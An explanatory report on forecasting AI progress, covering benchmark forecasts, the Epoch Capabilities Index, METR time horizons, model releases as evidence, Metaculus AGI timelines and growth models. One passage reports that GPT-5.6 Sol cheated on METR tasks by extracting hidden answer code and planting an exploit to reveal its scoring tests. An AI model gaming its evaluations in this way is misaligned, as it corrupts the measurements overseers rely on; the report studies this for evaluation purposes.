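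Errors in forecasts of benchmark scores have become smaller and less one-sided since 2021. The first forecast for MATH was too low by a factor of four. In 2025, the median respondent was nearly right on two tests, 7 points too high on one, and 13 and 20 points too low on the other two. The large errors that remain are mostly underestimates of AI. This improvement may not carry over to longer forecasts. The 2025 respondents followed AI closely and forecast only one year ahead, and a major result arrived halfway through. The 2022 tournament asked a broader group to forecast two or more years ahead.

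### Many tests on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, is an attempt to keep a continuous record as individual tests wear out. Epoch AI's *Impact report 2025* explains that it draws on more than three dozen benchmarks and needs at least four scores for each model. The method gives every model an ability and every test a difficulty, and relates them with an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (ability − difficulty)))

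Here s measures how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and values of s that together best reproduce all the known scores. If s is 0.1, a model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%, a model 10 points more able should score 73%, and one 40 points more able should score 98%.

Models that have taken several tests make it possible to place those tests on a common scale. Suppose one model scores 90% on an old test and 20% on a new one, and s is 0.1 for both. The formula then rates the new test about 36 points harder than the old one. A weaker model that has taken only the old test can then be placed on the same scale as a stronger one that has taken only the new test. When a test saturates, harder tests still distinguish the best models, so the index continues.

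In January 2026 the highest ECI was 154, for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and the top score had recently been rising by about 15.5 points a year. Cotra extrapolated that trend to forecast a top score of 169 at the end of 2026. The formula can also convert an ECI back into an expected score on a particular test. According to Planned Obsolescence, an ECI of 169 corresponds to about 85% on the original FrontierMath problems, though Cotra expected an actual score closer to 80% because progress tends to slow near a test's ceiling.

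The index measures the pace of progress well, but its units have no meaning outside the scale. Adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged. No human profession has an ECI, and the method doesn't determine which value an AI system needs to automate research or transform an economy, so a forecaster has to supply that threshold. From 154 points, at 15.5 points a year, a threshold of 200 gives a date around the end of 2028, 250 gives early 2032 and 300 gives 2035, but all three thresholds are guesses.

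The index is more useful in a forecast whose threshold comes from something else. For example, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* uses a doubling time of three and a half months for coding uplift. Surveys of Anthropic's staff alone implied about two months, but the AI Futures Project lengthened this because the company's newest model was above its long-term ECI trend.

### High scores and real work

Combining benchmarks does not correct a fault they share. *Beyond benchmarks* (Mogensen and Stockton), a summary of an interview with Cotra, objects that benchmark tasks are clean and self-contained, whereas real work is messy and open-ended. Test designers need tasks that a program can grade. An employee's tasks depend on other people, the goal can change halfway through, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. RE-Bench gives quick, clear feedback on one problem at a time, while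 researchers at an AI company work with millions of lines of code and run many experiments at once.

Computer science students complete about 72.4% of the tasks in the OSWorld benchmark, and by the end of 2025 the best AI system had reached 72.6%. Yet a few weeks later, Cotra was fairly sure that AI could not yet organise a children's birthday party for about twenty guests, including invitations, replies, food and a budget. She gave about an 80% chance that it could do so by the end of 2026. Each step resembles an OSWorld task, but organising the party also requires keeping track of all the steps for weeks and dealing with other people's answers.

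Measurements of productivity have also lagged behind scores. A 2025 randomised trial by METR found that AI made experienced software developers slower. The AI Futures Project estimated that uplift had reached only 17% of the level predicted in *AI 2027*, as an article in the newsletter Second Thoughts notes. The article attributes the project's overall figure of 65% mainly to measures not directly related to real-world abilities, such as benchmark scores and data centre construction.

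A later METR study, by contrast, found that developers worked 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI. METR thought the true effect was larger, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part and risk having to work without it. Mogensen and Stockton warn that problems with the method limit confidence in this result.

Revenue is the strongest evidence that AI is becoming more useful. Companies and individuals paid nearly five times as much for it at the end of 2025 as a year earlier, which is hard to explain if models were only getting better at tests. However, revenue can grow quickly while each customer uses AI for a small part of their work, so it does not show that AI can take over whole jobs.

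Published scores can also understate what AI can do, because companies decide when to release them. A developer could keep its best model for internal use and publish results only for weaker ones. Cotra proposes that companies report their highest internal scores on a fixed schedule, such as every three months. She also wants them to publish the share of changes to their own code that AI both wrote and reviewed with little human involvement. Regardless of test scores, that share would rise only if a company trusted AI with work it depends on.

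## METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon expresses AI ability in human working time, so a forecaster can ask when AI will manage a month's work or a year's. The units of the Epoch Capabilities Index, by contrast, mean nothing outside the index. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how often researchers, engineers and businesspeople share METR's chart. It also reports that the AI Futures Project called the test behind the chart the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

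### How METR measures it

METR first measures how long its tasks take people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so a task that takes one person one hour and another person four hours counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task for faults.

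*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks from RE-Bench, the HCAST collection, and a new set of very short tasks that could measure models from before 2023.

An AI system then attempts each task six times, using software that lets it run commands and see the results. A program scores the attempts, and reviewers check suspicious ones for cheating. METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the successes and failures. The curve gives the probability P that the AI system succeeds at a task that takes a person time t:

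P = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ H)^k)

H is the 50% time horizon, because P is one half when t equals H. The number k measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on LessWrong, gives METR's August 2025 time horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points imply a k of about 0.8. With that k, the curve predicts that GPT-5 would succeed at about 26% of eight-hour tasks.

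A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human two hours, though people often take it to mean that an AI system can work for two hours unattended. AI agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. Their chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

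A long task also has to be a single piece of work. METR would not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

### The doubling time

Kwa and colleagues found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks. It added 73, removed 15 and changed the definition or the human time of 53 others. It then re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* compares the trends:

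| Models released | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, revised suite | Growth per year, revised suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

METR kept the old estimates for models from before 2023, which is one reason the first row did not change. The trend since 2023 became steeper mainly because the revised suite lowered the estimates for older models and raised those for newer ones. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. In January 2026, a forecaster who used the post-2023 trend would therefore have moved their dates earlier, even though the models themselves had not changed.

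The new doubling time lies within the old one's confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that this agreement is weaker support than it appears, because the two suites share 155 tasks.

Errors in the human timings affect the doubling time much less than they affect individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis while allowing for failed human attempts, tasks with few attempts and tasks that nobody completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. At 131 days per doubling, the horizon takes about five months to grow by that factor. ErnestScribbler could not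 test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people, which could distort the doubling time as well.

### From 16 hours to a working year

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, extends METR's trend to a skilled person's working day, week, month and year, counting a month as 167 hours and a year as 2,000. The table below applies the doubling formula to the month and the year. It starts from 16 hours in May 2026, when METR published a figure of at least that much for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

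| Threshold | Doublings from 16 hours | Doubling every 131 days | Doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month (167 hours) | 3.4 | July 2027 | April 2028 |
| Work-year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | November 2028 | June 2030 |

Using a work-year instead of a work-month as the threshold delays the date by about 15 months at the faster rate and 25 months at the slower one. The slower rate delays the work-month date by about nine months and the work-year date by 19 months. The earliest and latest dates in the table are almost three years apart, although all four are calculated from the same measurement, assuming steady growth.

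### Running out of long tasks

Like MMLU, METR's suite began to saturate. It had too few tasks near the limit of what the best models could do. In 2025 the best models had horizons of roughly one to four hours. *How to game the METR plot* argues that the original suite's 14 tasks in that range were far too few to support conclusions about AGI timelines or which company was ahead.

The 2026 suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had timed people on only five of them. In early March 2026 its estimate of the 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower bound was close to the central estimate for the previous model, Opus 4.5. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described the suite as nearly saturated.

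The statistical method matters more when few tasks are left to separate the best models. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a mistake in its curve fitting had cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

In June, METR caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with its standard setup. METR (2026) counts a model as cheating if it exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it hid an exploit in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to score it.

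Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that counting the cheating attempts as failures put the 50% horizon at 11.3 hours, while counting them as successes put it above 270 hours. Leaving them out removed so much data from the most informative tasks that the estimate became too uncertain to use. METR did not consider any of the figures robust. The choice of scoring rule changed the estimate by more than four and a half doublings, equivalent to about 20 months of progress at the post-2023 rate.

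It is unclear whether an attempt in which a model cheats should be scored as a failure or a success. Scoring it as a failure understates the model's ability if the model could have solved the task honestly, while scoring it as a success gives the model credit for work it did not do.

### The November 2026 update

METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new suite has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

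These figures fit the trend since 2023. A horizon of 16 hours in May would grow to about 45 hours by 20 November if it doubled every 131 days, or about 30 hours if it doubled every seven months. If the horizon is now 40 hours and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach a work-month in mid-2027 and a work-year in the summer of 2028. Both dates are close to those in the faster column of the table above.

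The models did worse when METR tested them on work that depends on judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier had been clearly below it. METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on such tasks will remain hard to establish.

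### How forecasts of the horizon did

Progress in 2025 was faster than the original trend of doubling every seven months. On the revised suite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, has a horizon of 60 minutes. The original trend would have taken the best model to about 2 hours 25 minutes by November, but Claude Opus 4.5, released that month, reached 5 hours 20 minutes. Even the bottom of its confidence interval, 2 hours 50 minutes, was above the trend. With a doubling time of 131 days, the forecast would have been just over four hours.

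Forecasts of much faster growth also missed. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025), Ryan Greenblatt recalled reasonably compelling arguments that the 50% horizon could already have reached eight hours, more than three times GPT-5's. A reply to tdo pointed out that the accelerating curve in *AI 2027* implied an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of the year, compared with GPT-5's 25 minutes. That curve was much too high, since Opus 4.5's horizon was only about five hours even at 50%.

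In January, Cotra, who has since joined METR, forecast a median time horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she went higher because growth seemed to be speeding up. By early March, the result for Opus 4.6 had convinced her that her forecast was much too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gave weight to the model having solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, though she did not take its 12-hour figure literally. Her new guess for the end of 2026 was over 100 hours.

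The November figure of about a working week is well above her January median and close to her 80th percentile. It would have to more than double by the end of December to reach her March guess. The comparison is rough because METR has changed its tasks since she made both forecasts. Even so, her January forecast, which adjusted a long trend slightly for recent acceleration, may end up closer than the March revision she made after one surprising model.

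### Clean tasks and messy work

METR accepts that its tasks, like those in other benchmarks, are cleaner than real work. In its 2025 paper, METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and in later work performance dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

The people METR times on a task know little about the project beforehand. Someone who already works on the project would usually finish sooner, so METR recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new employee or freelance contractor. An eight-hour horizon therefore does not mean AI can do an experienced employee's daily work.

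Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap between METR's time horizons and those in real work, using data that OpenAI and Google published about their employees' work. He estimated METR horizons from the models' ECI scores. At 80% success, these estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as the horizon in Google's. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implies.

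A constant gap between METR's suite and real work would delay a forecast without changing its doubling time. If horizons on real work were always 33 times shorter, AI would reach any given length of real task about 22 months after it reached that length on the suite, at 131 days per doubling. A widening gap would be more serious, because METR's doubling time would be too short for real work. Naam's evidence for a widening gap covers only about four months, and he had to convert ECI scores into horizons because METR had not measured the models. A widening gap is still plausible, since developers can use automatic checks to train models on coding and mathematics but have no such checks for choosing a research direction.

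Other recent evidence supports a gap of some kind. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index, met the standard the organisation sets for its employees.

### Reliability and other fields

A 50% success rate would be unacceptable in most jobs. METR replies that the 50% and 80% trends are very similar, and it expects horizons at higher success rates to follow similar trends. If so, requiring more reliability delays the date when AI reaches a given horizon by a fixed amount. GPT-5's horizon at 50% was about five and a half times as long as its horizon at 80%. Closing that gap would take about two and a half doublings, or about 11 months at 131 days each.

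The delay is much longer if a job needs 99% reliability. On the fitted curve, GPT-5's 99% horizon is about 30 seconds, which is around eight doublings below its 50% horizon, or almost three years at the same rate. That figure is extrapolated far beyond the data used here to fit the curve, and METR does not publish 99% horizons. To measure them, METR would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. METR expects a similar trend at 99%, but this therefore remains untested.

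The suite consists mainly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. METR has looked at other fields and found similar exponential trends but different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. The focus on software is less of a drawback for forecasting automated AI research, since much of that work is programming. Forecasting transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense would also require horizons for other sciences and for physical work.

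### Is the growth exponential?

METR chose an exponential trend because it fitted the models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date. It also rejected a curve that levels off, because it had seen no sign of a slowdown. That comparison ended before most of the recent acceleration. The revised data give doubling times of 196 days measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. A switch to a faster exponential around 2024 would produce this pattern, but so would a growth rate that keeps rising, and the two imply very different dates for reaching a time horizon of one work-year.

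The time-horizon scale may distort the trend. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses the results of 26 AI systems to estimate how difficult tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes of human time but rose steadily elsewhere. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

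GPT-4's horizon was about 3.5 minutes on the revised suite, so the trend since 2023 includes this easy stretch, which may explain some of the trend's speed. It can't explain all of it, because the best horizon doubled about every 113 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was already past the easy stretch, to Opus 4.5.

Gregory Lewis makes a more general objection in *General capability* (2026). Claiming that AI is improving exponentially requires a scale on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same change in temperature. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. His argument rules out claims that AI's general ability doubles every few months. It is a weaker objection to forecasts of when the horizon itself will reach 167 hours, because they need only a stable trend in the measurements.

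### What length is enough?

METR does not say what horizon AI would need to automate AI research, and forecasters disagree widely. The AI Futures Project has used horizons of both one year and three years for its Automated Coder. Cotra has questioned whether a year-long task is a meaningful unit. Nobody can usefully divide an hour of debugging among several people, because each step depends on the one before. A month of software development is easier to divide, and companies nearly always split projects that take several years of work into smaller ones.

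If long projects are collections of shorter tasks, AI that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might be able to make progress on projects of any size. Some AI systems would divide up the work and keep records while others did the individual parts. Cotra doubts this would work completely, because people benefit from understanding the whole project, and dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. She thinks it could still work for a surprisingly large class of software projects.

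One of her colleagues at METR suggested measuring a task by how long a large team would take to finish it. For short tasks this is about the same as the time one person needs, but for long ones it can be much less. If team time is the better measure of difficulty, METR's reported horizon should grow faster than exponentially once tasks are long enough to divide among people.

At 131 days per doubling, lowering the threshold from 2,000 hours to 80 brings the date forward by about 20 months. It also means the idea can be tested soon. If the 50% horizon is 40 hours in November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach 80 hours in about March 2027, although consistent success at 80-hour tasks would take longer.

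## Model releases as evidence

In August 2025, just after OpenAI released GPT-5, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research expected METR's 50% time horizon to reach two working weeks (80 hours) around the start of 2028. METR's November 2026 trend implies a date about ten months earlier. GPT-5 had made Greenblatt more doubtful of very fast progress, but models released the following winter reduced his doubts, well before METR published that trend. He published his probabilities and reasons both times.

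### What GPT-5 changed

At the start of 2025, Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to automate all of AI research by the start of 2029, and 50% by the start of 2033. He thought AI capabilities might jump suddenly in 2025, because AI companies had begun to scale up reinforcement learning and were attempting much larger training runs than GPT-4's. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. If both efforts went well, the best model might reach an eight-hour horizon by August and come close to the ceiling of SWE-bench Verified.

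The companies did scale up, but no such jump followed. Greenblatt calculated that the horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer record. Even that modest speedup might have been a one-off gain from OpenAI's o3 model. He expected a doubling time of about 170 days over the next two years.

He then worked out what full automation by the start of 2029 would require. GPT-5 could do 25-minute tasks at 80% success, and he thought AI might start to speed up AI research substantially once it could do month-long tasks that reliably. Reaching month-long tasks takes between eight and nine doublings, or about four years at 170 days per doubling. To get there by the start of 2028, the horizon would have to double every 96 days, and he gave that a 25% chance. He also thought AI would probably need more than a year after that to automate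 all research engineering, and perhaps another three to eighteen months to automate the rest of AI research. He therefore cut his probability of full automation by the start of 2029 from 25% to about 15%.

His probability for 2033 fell only from 50% to 45%. A year of steady progress made a sudden breakthrough look less likely, but it also made him more confident that the trend had not begun to level off soon after GPT-4 and would continue.

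One reader asked whether Greenblatt was reading too much into a single model, since OpenAI might have wanted GPT-5 to be as small and cheap to run as possible while still matching its competitors. Greenblatt replied, in a comment published by Redwood Research (2025), that most of his revision did not come from GPT-5, whose release had only prompted him to write up what he had learned over the year.

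### Distance from the forecast

GPT-5 had the longest time horizon METR had yet published, and Greenblatt's forecast still moved later. A release is evidence only to the extent that it differs from what the forecaster already expected, because the forecast already includes the expected progress. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if the hypothesis is true ÷ chance of the result if it is false)

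Greenblatt's probability of full automation by 2029 fell from 25% to 15%, which roughly halved the odds. He was therefore treating the results of 2025 as about half as likely if full automation arrives by 2029 as if it does not. A result that is equally likely in both cases does not change the odds, however impressive the model is.

A few weeks before GPT-5's release, Greenblatt predicted that it would have a horizon of 2 hours 45 minutes and said that more than six hours would indicate very fast progress. METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes. At the 2025 doubling rate, GPT-5 was about five weeks behind his prediction but eight months behind the eight-hour scenario. The result was therefore slightly worse than he expected and strong evidence against the scenario that had kept his 2029 figure high.

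Five weeks is also within the measurement error. On METR's revised suite, GPT-5's horizon is about three and a half hours. Greenblatt's prediction was for the old tasks, so the new estimate does not prove him too pessimistic, but it shows that a half-hour shortfall meant little.

Many people expected far more of GPT-5 than Greenblatt did. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026*, Wiblin (2026) recalls that the public saw it as a massive flop even though it was in line with the existing trend. Someone who had extended the trend in the Epoch Capabilities Index had no reason to revise their forecast. *Yes, AI continues to make rapid progress* (2025) describes people citing GPT-5 as proof that AGI was not near. It also reports that Anthropic's Jack Clark said three weeks after the release that powerful AI was still "pretty well on track" to be buildable by the end of 2026.

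### The revision of 2026

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 both performed well above Greenblatt's expectations. That alone didn't change his forecast much, since some models will always beat the trend, but then Opus 4.6 exceeded his expectations again. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he raised his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 from about 15% to about 26%. He gave 30% on a looser definition, under which a company would rather dismiss all its human AI researchers than go back to the AI of 2020.

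This roughly doubled the odds, offsetting the August 2025 revision. But the 26% forecast in April 2026 left more than a year less time than the 25% forecast at the start of 2025, so it implied faster progress from that point on.

Greenblatt was most surprised by AI performance on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check. He gave AI agents two projects that he thought would take people between 3 and 30 years. With only occasional reminders from him, the agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code was of low quality. Claude had also written a C compiler, which translates C code into machine instructions, almost entirely by itself. Greenblatt tentatively put the 50% horizon between a month and several years for such tasks that needed little original thought.

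He had expected the time horizon on these tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's suite, but it now seemed to be about 20 times as long, and more than 100 times was plausible. He attributed the error to not properly accounting for two ways that easy checking helps. Developers can train models on such tasks automatically, and an agent can write its own tests and keep correcting its work until it passes them. A bad decision along the way then wastes time but rarely ruins the project.

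Most AI research, by contrast, needs expensive experiments, or judgement about which ideas to try and what the results mean. When Greenblatt asked agents to improve an already well-optimised AI system component, they made only a few days' to a little over a week's worth of progress, mainly because they chose poor ideas. He thought AI's judgement was improving much more slowly than its ability to carry out tasks. His revision therefore depends partly on how much AI research can be turned into work with cheap tests, and he was not confident about that.

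His August 2025 view of the pace now looks too cautious. At 170 days per doubling, GPT-5's time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes would have grown to about 16 hours by 20 November 2026, while the best models reached about a working week on METR's new suite. The comparison is imperfect because the tasks changed, but starting from GPT-5's revised figure still gives only 24 hours. His April forecast, that the 50% horizon on fairly difficult, easily checked software tasks would reach years or decades by the end of 2026, can soon be tested.

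### Dates, names and hidden models

Companies decide when to release a model and what to call it. In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, Metaculus user H559 (2023) opened the question *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5*. OpenAI announced it on 7 August 2025, almost 29 months after GPT-4. Soon afterwards, 15 forecasters gave a median of May 2027 for GPT-6, but OpenAI had reached GPT-6.2 by mid-November 2026.

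The interval between whole-numbered versions had roughly halved, but this apparent sharp acceleration depends on which model OpenAI chose to call GPT-5. It could have given that name to o1 or o3, the reasoning models it introduced in 2024. Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, counts them among the releases that shocked people, as GPT-4 had. If either had been called GPT-5, the interval before GPT-5 would have been much shorter and the one after it much longer, without any change in the technology.

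Version numbers are an equally unreliable measure of how large an advance a release is. Greenblatt thought GPT-5 was probably not built on a substantially better pretrained model, the base that a developer trains on large amounts of text before reinforcement learning. Claude Opus 4.5 changed more minds than GPT-5 did, despite its less impressive number. Wiblin describes how the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 but two months later, after trying newer ones, felt further behind in his profession than ever before.

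The best public model may also be weaker than the best model a company has, by an amount that varies between releases. OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024 and released it about four months later, and Wildeford found the released model underwhelming compared with the demonstration. Before GPT-5 came out, a reader of Redwood Research quoted OpenAI as saying that it would not release a model capable of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad "for many months". The model OpenAI chose to sell in August 2025, GPT-5, was therefore less capable than the best it could build.

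Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 without releasing it to the public, so outsiders had to rely largely on the company's own account. Anthropic reported a productivity gain of about fourfold, based on a survey of its technical staff. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt wrote that he would halve his median estimate of the time until AI matches human researchers in the looser sense above, from five years to two and a half, if the figure meant that staff were getting as much done as they would by working four times as fast. He thought such a speedup very unlikely, but Anthropic had published too little about the survey for him to know what the figure meant.

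### One model above the trend

Mythos Preview scored far above Anthropic's earlier trend on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026) estimates the scores from Anthropic's chart at about 153 for Opus 4.6 in early February and 161 for Mythos Preview in early April. At the old rate of about 15.5 points a year, an eight-point gain would have taken about six months.

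The size of the apparent speedup depends on where the new trend begins. Anthropic calculated that growth was 1.86 times as fast as before if the break came at Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it came at Opus 4.6. The size depends just as much on the announcement date. If Anthropic had announced the same model two months later, the eight points would have taken four months instead of two, and growth since Opus 4.6 would have looked half as fast.

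Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Opus 4.7, which was back on the old trend. Mythos reportedly belonged to a new tier of larger models, so the difference between the two may reflect Anthropic's product range more than a change of pace. Forecasting AI Futures concluded that Mythos Preview was probably an outlier. If it were not, the report calculated, the 50% horizon would have been about 87 hours in April and, doubling every month, would have passed five years of work by the end of 2026. METR's November figure was about a working week, less than half the 87 hours assumed for April.

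A forecaster can guard against outliers by waiting for several releases, preferably from more than one company. Greenblatt did this over the winter, giving Opus 4.5 limited weight until later models confirmed it. Waiting delays the update by a few months, but a single model can shift an extrapolation by years.

### How Metaculus moved

Metaculus has two long-running questions on AGI, one about the "general AI system" described earlier and an easier one about "weakly general" AI. The table gives the median forecast for each at various times.

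| Time of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | – | 4 April 2030 |
| 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | – |
| 5 September 2025 | 16 April 2027 | – |
| 13 October 2025 | 15 August 2027 | October 2033 |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| About June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 |
| Between late July and late October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |
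| Late 2026 | – | 15 April 2030 |

GPT-5 had almost no immediate effect on forecasts. On the question about weakly general AI, the median date a month after the release was only 16 days earlier than three weeks before the release. It then slipped by six months by the end of October. Small movements in these medians mean little. In the second half of October, for example, the date for weakly general AI slipped by two months, while the date for general AI moved about four months earlier.

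80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* (2026) attributes the pessimism of late 2025 to a broader reassessment. Reinforcement learning had made models much better at mathematics and coding, but not at messier tasks such as booking a flight. Much of the gain also seemed to come from letting models think for longer, which raises the cost of answering each question and could not keep growing at the same rate. By July 2026, Wiblin, who wrote the piece, had listed evidence that longer thinking had mattered less than people believed. He said the piece might be "the worst-timed thing" he had ever published, because opinion had turned while he was finishing it.

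Metaculus forecasters were slow to shorten their timelines. In about June 2026, after Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, they still expected general AI in February 2033, and their date for weakly general AI was eight months later than it had been the previous October. Greenblatt had made most of his revision in February. A Forecasting Research Institute survey that closed in May found that experts and superforecasters had raised their expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months. The Metaculus median for general AI moved more than two years earlier in the second half of the year, to November 2030, and reached April 2030 by late 2026.

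That is within two weeks of the date Metaculus showed in early 2025. 80,000 Hours puts the early 2025 forecast later, at July 2031, but on either figure the delay added during 2025 had disappeared by the end of 2026. The expected wait had shrunk from about five years to less than three and a half, simply because time had passed and the date was almost unchanged.

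## Growth, interest rates, revenue and jobs

A forecaster who starts from a new model's abilities still has to guess how much they will change the world. Economic indicators measure that change, or investors' expectations of it, more directly. They include growth in world output, long-term interest rates, AI companies' revenue, employment and productivity.

### Two models of long-run growth

The economist Robin Hanson divides economic history into growth modes, long periods in which world output doubles at a steady rate. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted three modes to estimates of output going back two million years.

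| Mode | Output doubles every | Became dominant | Speed compared with the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 246 times as fast |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 144 times as fast |

Hanson counted a period before hunting in which the largest animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years. If the transition to the next growth mode sped up growth by as much as one of these earlier transitions did, world output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

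To date the next mode, Hanson assumed that industry would last for as many doublings of output as an earlier mode. Farming lasted for 7.6 doublings and hunting for 8.9. Industry had already passed both, so the method gave dates of 1976 and 1996, and no new mode appeared in either year. A comparison with brain growth gave 2072, and another way of counting doublings gave 2067, 2075 and 2120. Hanson acknowledged that the method was worse at predicting timing than growth rates. Using only data up to 1900 gave almost the same industrial doubling time, 6.4 years, but moved the start of industrial dominance from 2020 to 2060.

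World output has since grown more slowly than the table's last row implies. In Hanson's formula, industry overtakes farming in 2020, when output should be doubling about every 12 or 13 years, with the doubling time eventually falling to 6.3 years. World output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019.

The same history could also reflect continuous acceleration, as Cold Takes' *A Note on Historical Economic Growth* points out. David Roodman built a model of this kind for Open Philanthropy in 2020, using estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. In his model the growth rate rises with the size of the economy, and random shocks stand for events such as the Black Death. Without the shocks, the fitted curve is roughly

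output ∝ 1 ÷ (2047 − year)^1.8

so output rises about sixtyfold each time the number of years left before 2047 falls by a factor of ten. In 2047 it becomes infinite. With the shocks included, 2047 is the median year of this "explosion", with a 95% range of 16 years either side.

Technology causes the acceleration. Roodman imagines an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which together produce one unit of output. If investment doubles all four within a generation, the added labour, capital and skills double output, and the added technology doubles it again, to four units. The next generation can invest four times as much, which triples each input from two units to six and raises output ninefold, to 36.

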